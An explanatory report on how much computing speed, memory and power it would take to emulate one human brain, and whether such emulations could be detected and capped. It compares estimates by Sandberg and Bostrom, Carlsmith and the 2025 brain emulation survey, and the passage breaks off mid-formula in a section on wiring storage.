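# How small a computer could run one emulated human mind, and what that means for detecting it

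## What an emulated mind asks of a computer

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain's owner does. No emulation of a human being exists, and none is close. Researchers have tried since at least 2008 to work out how large a computer one would need, partly because the answer affects who could run it. Only governments and a few large companies could run a mind that fills a data centre, but almost anybody could run one that fits on a laptop.

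### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it slightly raises or lowers the voltage of each receiving cell. When a cell's voltage crosses a threshold, that cell spikes too. Synapses differ in strength and their strengths change with use, which is how neuroscientists think brains learn. Most neurons are silent most of the time. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical resting rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second for human cortex and hippocampus, with some cortical cells reaching 10 to 20 or more during a task.

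Synapses are harder to count than neurons. The same survey gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and the one fairly precise figure, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, uses 170 trillion, or roughly 2,000 per neuron. This is a sensible standard because the cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons but few of its synapses (5.4 trillion in a 2021 Japanese model), and adding those to the neocortex gives almost exactly 170 trillion. The true number could still be several times higher, and any estimate of memory or speed would rise with it.

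### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which set out the field's programme. A simulation can match a system's outputs by any method, while an emulation matches them by reproducing, at a chosen level of detail, the chain of causes inside the system that produces them.

Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model can pick up the author's style and opinions and write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the author would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model falls short because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the author's brain.

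A language model that imitates one person's prose can run on a laptop today, but emulating that person's brain is much more demanding. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion essay for newcomers, Schons (2025) proposes that a faithful emulation needs a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, a variety of neural and non-neural cells, connections that grow and disappear, neurons with several internal compartments, the brain's interacting chemical signalling systems, millisecond timing, and a virtual body for the brain to control.

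An emulation can treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires, split it into compartments that each have their own electrical behaviour, or simulate its individual molecules. Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs to behave as the original person would, which is why the 2008 estimates of the required computing speed span fifteen orders of magnitude.

No one has faithfully emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons and a wiring diagram published in 1986. The human brain has no complete wiring diagram. The largest piece of it imaged finely enough to show synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully proofread neurons among that piece's roughly 16,000 cells.

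A handful of supercomputer runs have simulated as many neurons as a human brain has. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, reports that the group extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its own members and used about 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They used brain scans to set the odds of a connection between regions and a random number generator to fill in the individual synapses, so the network does not reproduce any particular person's brain. The strengths of the synapses never changed during the run, so the network cannot learn.

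A model trained on brain recordings counts as an emulation only if both its inner workings and its outputs match the brain's, so a "digital twin" in a headline may not be an emulation. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains* (2026) uses the phrase for something close to one, a recreation of a single brain that can still learn and adapt, and treats it as a future goal. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project that plans to spend five years collecting data to train its model, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible.

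### The footprint of a running mind

The footprint of an emulation is the hardware that one running mind occupies. It has four parts:

- **Operations per second**, in FLOP/s (floating point operations per second), the usual measure of computing speed. One operation is a single addition or multiplication.
- **Memory**, the fast storage that holds the model's current state. Most of it goes to synapses, since each one needs at least a target and a strength.
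- **Memory bandwidth**, the rate at which the processor can read and write that memory.
- **Power**, in watts.

All of these depend on how fast the mind runs. An emulation runs in real time when the computer takes one second to compute one second of brain activity. Researchers measure speed with a real-time factor, which *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) defines as clock time divided by biological time, so a factor of 120 means 120 times slower than real time. Small networks can easily run faster than real time. One machine built from reprogrammable chips ran a standard model of a patch of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, at twenty times biological speed. The Fudan simulation ran up to about 120 times slower than real time, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity.

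An emulated mind running at half speed needs half the operations per second and half the bandwidth, but just as much memory, because every synapse must be stored even when it is inactive. The owner could move part of the state to disk, which is cheaper but far slower, and the mind would then slow down further.

A mouse brain, for example, has about 70 million neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of it needs around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (a hundred trillion operations a second) and one to two terabytes of memory. One Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, a recent data-centre chip, can compute about that fast. But it holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model needs between four and seven chips to store its synapses, and most of their arithmetic capacity goes unused. A faster chip with the same memory would not reduce the number needed.

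The general rule is to divide each requirement by what one chip supplies and take the largest answer:

chips needed = max(*F*/*f*, *M*/*m*, *B*/*b*)

Here *F*, *M* and *B* are the operations per second, memory and bandwidth that the mind requires, and *f*, *m* and *b* are what one chip provides. With the older Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, the memory term for the mouse is 13 to 25 chips. This agrees with Schons's figure of about 20. For a human brain modelled just as simply, Schons gives a figure of 20,000 chips.

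The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the chips share the work perfectly and exchange data without delay. Feng and colleagues' whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 of LineShine's computers to fit. When they spread it over 18,432, the machine sustained about 24 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly 1% of those computers' theoretical peak. Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic but requires fetching small pieces of data from scattered places in memory, so the processors spend much of their time waiting.

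Whether arithmetic, bandwidth or memory is the limit also depends on the program. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a detailed model of a human brain would need about 200,000 H100s for arithmetic alone. Bandwidth raises the number further, because the simplest kind of program reads every synapse 10,000 times a second. If the program instead updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, both demands fall sharply and memory becomes the limit, at 10,000 to 40,000 chips. The memo describes these estimates, which were made with Anthropic's Claude, as rough, so the order of the limits is more reliable than the totals.

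In a data centre, power use mostly follows from the number of chips, which the other three quantities determine. In a phone or laptop, power is itself a limit, because a thin case can shed only so much heat and a battery holds only so much charge. Power use is also the part of the footprint that an outsider can most easily observe.

### Five reference machines

The table gives round values for hardware in use in 2026. The values for the three consumer machines describe the top of each class and could be off by a third in either direction.

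| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Fast memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (high-end) | 3 × 10¹² | 12 GB | 80 GB/s | 5 W |
| Laptop (best available) | 2 × 10¹³ | 128 GB | 600 GB/s | 100 W |
| Desktop with a top graphics card | 10¹⁴ | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 800 W |
| Server rack (72 Blackwell Ultra chips) | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 20 TB | 580 TB/s | 140 kW |
| Large cluster (100,000 H100s) | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 8 PB | 330 PB/s | 150 MW |

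The speeds in the table are lower than the advertised ones because manufacturers quote the speed of special circuits in AI chips that multiply large blocks of numbers. Brain simulation cannot use these circuits, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which gives an H100's speed for this kind of work as 67 × 10¹² FLOP/s. By the usual AI measure, a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, some fifteen times the value in the table.

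The laptop row describes the best laptop, because a mind too big for that one is too big for all of them. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. The best laptop has four times as much memory as the desktop's graphics card but computes about five times more slowly, so it is the better host if memory limits the emulation. The desktop has other memory, but its graphics card reaches it much more slowly. The cluster's bandwidth is the total of the speeds at which its chips each read their own memory, and traffic between chips is slower.

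Schons estimates that a digital neuron with its synapses takes between 1 and 100 kilobytes. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, so its whole brain takes at most 14 gigabytes and fits easily on a good laptop. By the same estimate, a mouse brain takes between 70 gigabytes, which fits on the best laptop, and 7 terabytes, which needs a good part of a rack.

### Why anyone would count running minds

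An emulation is a file, so whoever has it can start a second copy as easily as the first, and each copy begins with all of the original person's memories and skills. Hardware limits how many can run at once. By the memo's estimate, the world's entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations at 20,000 H100s each, if it did nothing else.

A government might want to limit that number by law, by licensing each running copy or capping the total, partly to protect the copies' welfare. If an emulation can suffer, someone who runs it in secret can mistreat it unseen, restart it from the same moment, and do it again. With a register of running minds, inspectors would at least know where to look. Even some well-meant uses raise welfare concerns. The memo points out that training a cheaper imitation on an emulation's behaviour could mean putting a person through years of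 experience to generate the data.

The other main reason is power. An employer could staff a whole company with copies of one excellent and obedient worker, and a ruler could staff an army or a police force the same way. This is far-fetched at present prices, because the memo estimates that one emulation costs about $40,000 an hour, or 40 to 200 times as much as hiring a senior professional for the same work. But the cost falls as the hardware needed shrinks, and a mind that fits on a laptop would be cheap to copy as well as easy to hide.

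Some people would object to such a cap. If emulations are people, the cap limits how many people may exist, and enforcing it could mean switching someone off. If they are not, the welfare argument no longer applies and only the argument about power remains. A licence that protects the copies already running is easier to defend than a fixed ceiling, but both require some way to find undeclared minds.

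As long as each mind needs thousands of data-centre chips, inspectors can enforce a limit by watching a modest number of large, power-hungry sites. Some claim that the limit becomes unenforceable once a mind can run on an ordinary consumer device, because nobody can inspect every laptop.

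## How many operations per second one mind needs

The best laptop of 2026 can do about 2 × 10¹³ useful operations per second in a brain simulation. Published estimates of what one human mind needs in real time range from about a twentieth of that to more than 10²⁵. If the lowest estimates are right, a laptop would be fast enough to run a hidden mind, but if the highest are right, all the world's AI chips together would be several thousand times too slow to run one in real time.

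Almost every estimate is the product of the number of parts in the model, the number of operations needed to update one part, and the number of updates per second. Researchers disagree about what counts as a part and how many operations each one needs. The result also depends to a surprising degree on whether inactive parts need any operations.

### Levels of detail

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) did this multiplication for a series of increasingly detailed models. Six rows from their table show the pattern.

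| Level of detail | Parts | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Metabolome | 10¹⁸ chemical quantities | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Distribution of protein complexes | 10²¹ quantities | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
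| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

A population model tracks the average activity of 100 million groups of about a thousand neurons each. It contains no individual synapses, so it is hard to see how it could hold one person's memories. A spiking model includes every neuron and every connection but treats each neuron as a single point. An electrophysiology model simulates the cell's electrical behaviour in detail. It divides each neuron into some 10,000 compartments and follows about ten quantities in each. A model of the metabolome, the set of small molecules that take part in the cell's chemistry, follows a hundred of these molecules in each of 10¹⁶ compartments. The model in the second-to-last row tracks where proteins gather inside the cell, and the model in the last row tracks every molecule individually.

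Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures "quite debatable". Their factors for spiking neurons multiply to 10¹⁹ operations per second, not the listed 10¹⁸. But the roadmap assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, about six times the more recent count of 170 trillion. With the lower count, the product is 1.7 × 10¹⁸, so the listed figure is close enough to keep.

The electrophysiology row is less consistent. At 10³ operations per compartment per millisecond, or 10⁶ per second, its 10¹⁵ compartments need 10²¹ FLOP/s, a tenth of the table's figure. An appendix estimates only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for a similar model, using 10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ compartments per neuron and 1,200 operations per compartment. However, 1,200 operations cover only one millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how the channels in a cell's membrane produce a spike. A full second takes a thousand times as many, which raises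 the total to 1.2 × 10²¹. Both calculations therefore give about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is the better figure for this level.

For arithmetic alone, at 67 × 10¹² FLOP/s per H100, a population model needs 15 chips, a spiking model needs 15,000, and a model with 10,000 compartments per neuron needs 15 million. The last figure is more than a third of the 40 million H100-equivalents that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* projects worldwide at the end of 2026. A metabolic model needs about 150 billion chips.

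The earlier estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected were no closer to one another. Merkle scaled up from the retina to the whole brain and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second. Kurzweil multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and by 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶. Tuszynski treated the protein tubes inside cells as bits that switch every nanosecond, and got 10²⁸.

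### Enough to match a brain's abilities

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the most careful estimate near the bottom of the range. It estimates the speed that would be enough to perform any mental task a human can, given the right software, which is slightly different from the speed needed to emulate a human mind. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts and did the work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI systems might match people.

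The main estimation method models the signals between neurons. Processes inside a neuron can affect thinking only by changing the signals it sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. Most of the computation then goes to processing spikes as they arrive at synapses.

Carlsmith assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses per second. Many older estimates use a rate of about 100 per second, and the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. Energy use supports the lower rate, since Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Electrodes also tend to pick up active neurons and miss quiet ones, so recorded rates are probably too high.

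In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving cell. The strength need not be precise, because a synapse seems to have rather few distinguishable strengths, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough where ordinary computing uses 32. The high estimate is 100 operations per spike. That covers the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, which Sarpeshkar estimates takes 40 operations, and leaves room for processes nobody has thought of. With 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second and 1 to 100 operations for each, the synapses need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

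An emulation must also compute whether each neuron fires, which takes roughly as much computation as the synapses do. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but a typical model updates each neuron's voltage a thousand times a second or more, while Carlsmith counts operations for a synapse only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the same work, allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The simplest spiking models need 5,000 to 13,000, well within that range. The top figure covers the Hodgkin–Huxley equations applied to the cell as a single compartment, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more than necessary. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

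Learning is the least certain part of the estimate, but several models of it fit within the same range, and much of it happens slowly, so it needs fewer operations per second. Carlsmith argues that the brain's other ways of signalling, such as diffusing chemicals and local electric fields, add little because they are slower, less spatially precise, less common or less clearly relevant to thinking. The overall range therefore stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

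Two cross-checks loosely support this. One scales up from the retina, which Moravec estimated does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second. Scaling by weight, cells, synapses or energy gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Newer neural networks predict the retina's output more accurately but use far more arithmetic, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith puts little weight on either estimate, partly because the networks may be wasteful. The other check uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's energy budget limits how much bit-erasing computation it can do. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* also quotes an analysis that compared AI systems with pieces of the brain on narrow tasks and concluded that machines of around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

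The range could still be too low. If a program has to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, the count rises from at most 10¹⁵ events a second to as many as 10¹⁸, before multiplying by the operations per event. Neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models allow. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of one large cortical cell, and needed seven layers of 128 channels each to do it well. Giving every neuron in the brain a network like that would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. A smaller network might have been enough, though, and the detailed model may be wrong.

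More importantly, Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities, whereas an emulation has to reproduce one particular brain. Carlsmith compares the exercise to looking at an old steel bridge and asking how many bricks it would take to build one that carries the same traffic. The new bridge need not resemble the old one. An image classifier that recognised objects as well as a person's visual cortex would count towards Carlsmith's estimate, but it would be useless as part of an emulation of that person.

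The gap between the two is smaller than it sounds, because the main method counts every spike and synapse, and an emulation at that level of detail would need about as much computation. However, some arguments that the lower figures are enough rely on shortcuts that would be hard to use in an emulation. If many neurons do nearly the same thing, an AI developer can replace them with one, but someone emulating a person would have to show that the replacement left the person unchanged.

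Simple models also reproduce individual cells only roughly. In tests that Carlsmith reviews, simplified models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. Those tests used cells outside the living brain, and the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing any processing in the cell's branches. Nobody knows whether errors this large would change a person or matter no more than the brain's ordinary noise. For an emulation, the upper half of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, seems more sensible, and even that assumes fairly simple neurons and a program that does no computation for idle synapses.

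### The 2025 scenarios

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computation needed for emulation using two models that they chose to bracket much of today's work. Their lower bound uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, in which the only changing quantity is a voltage that rises with input, leaks away over time, and resets after each spike. Each neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, which for 86 billion neurons is only 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The synapses need much more. Each one has a response that rises and decays, and an ordinary program updates it every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. Even one operation per synapse per update would come to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

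The richer scenario gives each neuron five compartments, each with its own Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which is probably enough to capture much of the computing that a neuron does in its branches. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which a synapse has a limited stock of resources that runs down with use and recovers over time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes the cost of each part from the files of the survey's public *Data Repository* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2026):

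neurons: 8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

synapses: 1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8.0 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The sum is 1.39 × 10¹⁹, which matches the total the memo cites from the repository. The operation counts per synapse and per neuron also look reasonable. At 10,000 ticks a second, 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse is eight operations per tick, about what it takes to advance three variables by one time step. Each neuron gets 345 operations per tick, or 69 per compartment. Published estimates for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are usually about 120 operations for the same interval, so the figure for neurons might be low by a factor of two. That would hardly change the total, since synapses make up 98% of it.

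Whether any existing machine is fast enough for the richer model depends on which of the machine's circuits one counts. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the model with the advertised peak speed of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, and conclude that a system of that class is fast enough. The memo counts only the speed that a brain simulation can use, which seems right, and by that measure the model needs two such clusters.

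Most of the gap between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ comes from how often each synapse is updated, not from a disagreement about neuroscience. Both estimates assume roughly ten operations per update, but the 2025 scenario updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, while Carlsmith's estimate counts an update only when a spike arrives, about once a second. A program that skips idle synapses closes most of the gap.

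### What the richer scenario leaves out

Neither 2025 scenario includes long-term plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that underlies memory. Zanichelli and colleagues state that such an emulation could not form new memories. By the memo's estimate, it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes.

Plasticity seems to add a manageable amount of computation. One common rule strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. The memo estimates that this rule takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a negligible share of the total. Rules that follow the calcium level inside each synapse need more computation, because calcium changes continuously, not only when spikes arrive. The memo's central guess is that plasticity doubles the total arithmetic, to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, though the factor could be five if calcium needs finer time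 steps.

Adding more compartments would also require fairly little extra computation at first. Some researchers think a faithful neuron model might need hundreds. Going from five to a hundred multiplies the neurons' share by twenty, to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, but raises the total by only about 40%, because the synapses already account for most of it.

The scenarios also leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, some of which influence signalling. A brain has about 85 billion of them, roughly as many as it has neurons. If simulating each one took as many operations as simulating a five-compartment neuron, they would add 2% to the total. They would nearly double the total in a program that skips idle synapses, because neurons account for most of the operations there.

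The computation needed for neuromodulators is harder to estimate. These are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and they include hundreds of neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can linger for a long time after release. Worms that lack particular neuropeptides have many behavioural defects, and in people the neuropeptide oxytocin affects the bond between mother and child. Carlsmith's argument that neuromodulators need little arithmetic is persuasive, because they act slowly and broadly. But an emulation without them might be a different person, so they matter a good deal even if they add very few FLOP/s.

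An emulated person also needs a simulated body and environment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing virtual world would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, mostly for realistic vision, and called this a minuscule fraction of what the brain needs. That holds if the brain takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but at 10¹⁵ the virtual world is a substantial part of the total. It also takes more than ten times what the best laptop can do. Someone running a mind on a small machine would presumably use a crude environment, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought a person could perhaps adapt to but would probably find confining.

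### The largest simulations to date

No simulation has come close to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The Fudan simulation of 2024, which had as many neurons as a human brain, ran on 14,000 graphics chips, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and was still up to 120 times slower than real time. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, real time would take 1.7 million of them. Speed would rise less than that, because passing spikes between chips takes up a larger share of the running time on a larger machine. The LineShine run sustained nearly 600 times fewer operations per second than the richer 2025 scenario needs.

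A 2025 project prioritised detail over size. Scientists at the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications led a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion. The model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It represents each neuron's internal structure, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, and simulates the cortex at rest. A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons and 6,500 times as many synapses. Fugaku's peak is about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so no existing computer could simulate a human brain at the same detail and speed.

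Zanichelli and colleagues find that one modern graphics chip can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system. At 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse, an H100 could handle about 800 million synapses of the richer kind, many times more than a fruit fly has. Whole-brain models of the fly already reproduce some known behaviour of its circuits. Computing power therefore has little to do with why nobody has faithfully emulated a fly. Researchers lack measurements of how each neuron and synapse behaves.

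The human-scale runs have a worse version of the same problem. They show that a computer can work through that many equations, but without a human wiring diagram or a recording of every cell, there is nothing to check the result against. A run could be a thousand times too simple or a hundred times more detailed than necessary and look much the same.

### Narrowing the range

These estimates differ partly because of programming and partly because of biology. The gap between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ depends mostly on how programs handle idle synapses, as the comparison with Carlsmith showed, and programmers can already work on that. The gap between 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ depends mainly on how many compartments are needed to model a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report a common view that two to five are enough in many situations. If that holds for most cells, this gap largely disappears.

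Going beyond 10²¹ operations per second means computing the cell's chemistry as the mind runs, and both sides have real arguments about whether that is necessary. Chemistry clearly matters to who a person is. The LessWrong memo cites three signs that the rules by which synapses change are sensitive to molecular detail: antidepressants alter emotional processing, sedatives impair memory, and a single change in one enzyme measurably affects how people think.

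An emulation may not have to simulate the molecules. Researchers could simulate a synapse in full chemical detail once, or measure it in a dish, work out the rule that its chemistry implements, and put only that rule into the running emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the most detailed molecular simulations to be useful mainly in this indirect way. Even one such simulation would take a lot of computation. The memo cites a 2025 simulation of about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse, which took about 2,400 processor-core hours to cover ten seconds of biological time. It estimates that one experiment long enough to be useful for learning rules would take 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, but this work would not have to be repeated for every second that the mind runs. Unless no such rule can capture the chemistry, the 10²⁵ figure applies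 to the research and not to running a mind.

How much detail an emulation needs is a question for experiment. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed building the most detailed model possible of a small system, then removing features one by one to see when its behaviour starts to change. Features that can be removed without a noticeable effect can be left out of the operation count. The detailed model may itself be wrong, so the real test needs an animal.

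Zanichelli and colleagues propose this approach, which they call "detail-first". Researchers would record the activity of neurons in a living worm, larval zebrafish or fruit fly, then map the same animal's wiring and molecules after its death. They could then fit increasingly detailed models to the data and test how well each predicts activity left out of the fitting. They would start with point neurons, move to five compartments per neuron, then many, then add neuropeptides, and stop when extra detail no longer improved the predictions by more than the animal's own trial-to-trial variation. For a brain the size of a fly's, the computing would be easier than the experiments.

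ZAPBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests how well a model predicts 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish from the 10 seconds before. The recordings have about one frame per second, far too slow to show single spikes, so a model could score well and still get spike timing wrong. No method yet records every spike from every neuron in any animal. Many different models also tend to fit passive recordings equally well. To tell these models apart, experimenters need to switch chosen neurons on or off, which they can do with light in genetically modified animals, and check whether each model reacts as the animal does.

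Results from small animals would change the human estimate a lot. If point neurons with a few numbers per synapse predict a fly as well as more detailed models do, the case for 10²¹ operations per second becomes much weaker, and the human figure is probably between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸, depending on how well the software avoids idle synapses. If the fly's chemistry has to be simulated in full, a laptop won't run a human mind for as far ahead as anyone can usefully forecast. Even if simple models work for the fly, human neurons might need more compartments. Slow learning is a bigger worry, because an emulation with slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses could pass every test that lasts a few minutes and still become a different person over months.

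## How much memory one mind needs

A program that skips idle synapses does far less arithmetic, but it still has to store them all. In the richer 2025 scenario, skipping cuts the load from 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s to about 3 × 10¹⁷, which 5,000 H100s could supply at full speed, but holding the same synapses in fast memory takes about 34,000 H100s.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected speed to be a more serious problem than memory. They thought a large computer would be able to hold a brain's state within the foreseeable future. Since then speed has grown much faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, which in 2004 had 10 terabytes of memory and ran at 41 × 10¹² FLOP/s, with the American supercomputer El Capitan, which has 5,400 terabytes and reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Speed rose about 42,400-fold and memory 540-fold. They list memory capacity and the links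 between chips, rather than raw speed, as the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains.

### Sixteen bytes per synapse

At ordinary 32-bit precision, a synapse in the richer scenario takes about 16 bytes:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 16 bytes ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ bytes = 2.7 petabytes

Four of the bytes give the address of the receiving neuron. The other twelve can hold three numbers, such as the synapse's strength, the resources it has left after recent spikes, and the share of those resources that the next spike will use. A program doesn't need to store the brief current from each spike separately, because currents that fade at the same rate add up and can be kept as one running total per neuron.

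The neurons themselves take up very little memory. If each neuron has five compartments, and each compartment has a voltage and three numbers describing its channels, 86 billion neurons need about 7 terabytes, a quarter of one percent of the total.

A four-byte address is too short, because it can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons and the brain has twenty times that many. It works only on a machine made of many chips, each holding a few million neurons, where it needs to identify a neuron only within its chip. The program then needs another list of which chips to notify when a neuron fires.

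This total leaves out the memory the emulation needs to learn. The simplest learning rule, which compares the timing of two cells' spikes, adds little because a program can record recent spikes once per neuron. Rules that depend on calcium need a calcium level for every synapse, and the slow processes that determine whether a change becomes permanent need their own markers. A rough allowance for all of this is another 16 bytes per synapse, which doubles the total to 5.4 petabytes. That is the memory of 68,000 H100s, and it would fill El Capitan's fast memory almost exactly. The allowance could easily be off by a factor of two, because nobody knows which learning rules the brain uses.

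### The 2008 storage table

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated memory for the same levels of detail as speed.

| Level of detail | Items to store | Bytes per item | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 5 | 50 |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 8 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁶ variables | 1 | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | 10¹⁸ chemical quantities | 1 | 10⁶ |
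| Distribution of protein complexes | 10²¹ quantities | 1 | 10⁹ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 31 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |

In the roadmap, going from spiking neurons to detailed electrophysiology multiplies the required speed by ten thousand (about a thousand with the corrected figure of 10²¹ FLOP/s) but raises the memory by only a quarter. Memory estimates therefore depend less than speed estimates on how many compartments a neuron needs, which is unsettled. Adding the cell's chemistry multiplies the memory by a hundred or more.

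The spiking row uses half as many bytes per synapse as the 2025 scenario but six times as many synapses. With 170 trillion synapses, its total falls to about 1,400 terabytes. The electrophysiology row covers only the insides of neurons, not the connections between them. Adding the connections at 8 bytes each and using the newer counts of neurons and synapses gives 10,000 terabytes again.

An appendix to the roadmap gives a far larger figure, which must be a mistake. It assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 14 one-byte numbers per compartment, and lists the total as 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits. The correct total is 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits, or 14,000 terabytes, which agrees well with the table. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the 2008 range, so their summary makes the memory needed for models of this kind look much more uncertain than it is.

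### Recording the wiring

Most of the bytes in a compact description of a brain would record which neurons connect and where. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) rounds this up to 5 bytes and adds a 2-byte label for the contact point on each side of the synapse, so identifying both neurons and their contact points takes 14 bytes per synapse. Listing each sending neuron once, followed by all its synapses, reduces this to 9 bytes. For 170 trillion synapses, the two formats take 2.4 and 1.5 petabytes, not including synapse strengths. The paper's own totals for the wiring of 86 billion neurons range from 0.39 to 18 petabytes, mainly because they allow for 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron.

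A list of addresses wastes some space, because the order of the entries means nothing. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*, a 2016 paper on how networks learn, uses a formula that counts only the pattern of connections. If a fraction ρ of all possible connections exists, each existing one carries *H*(ρ)/ρ bits, where

*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

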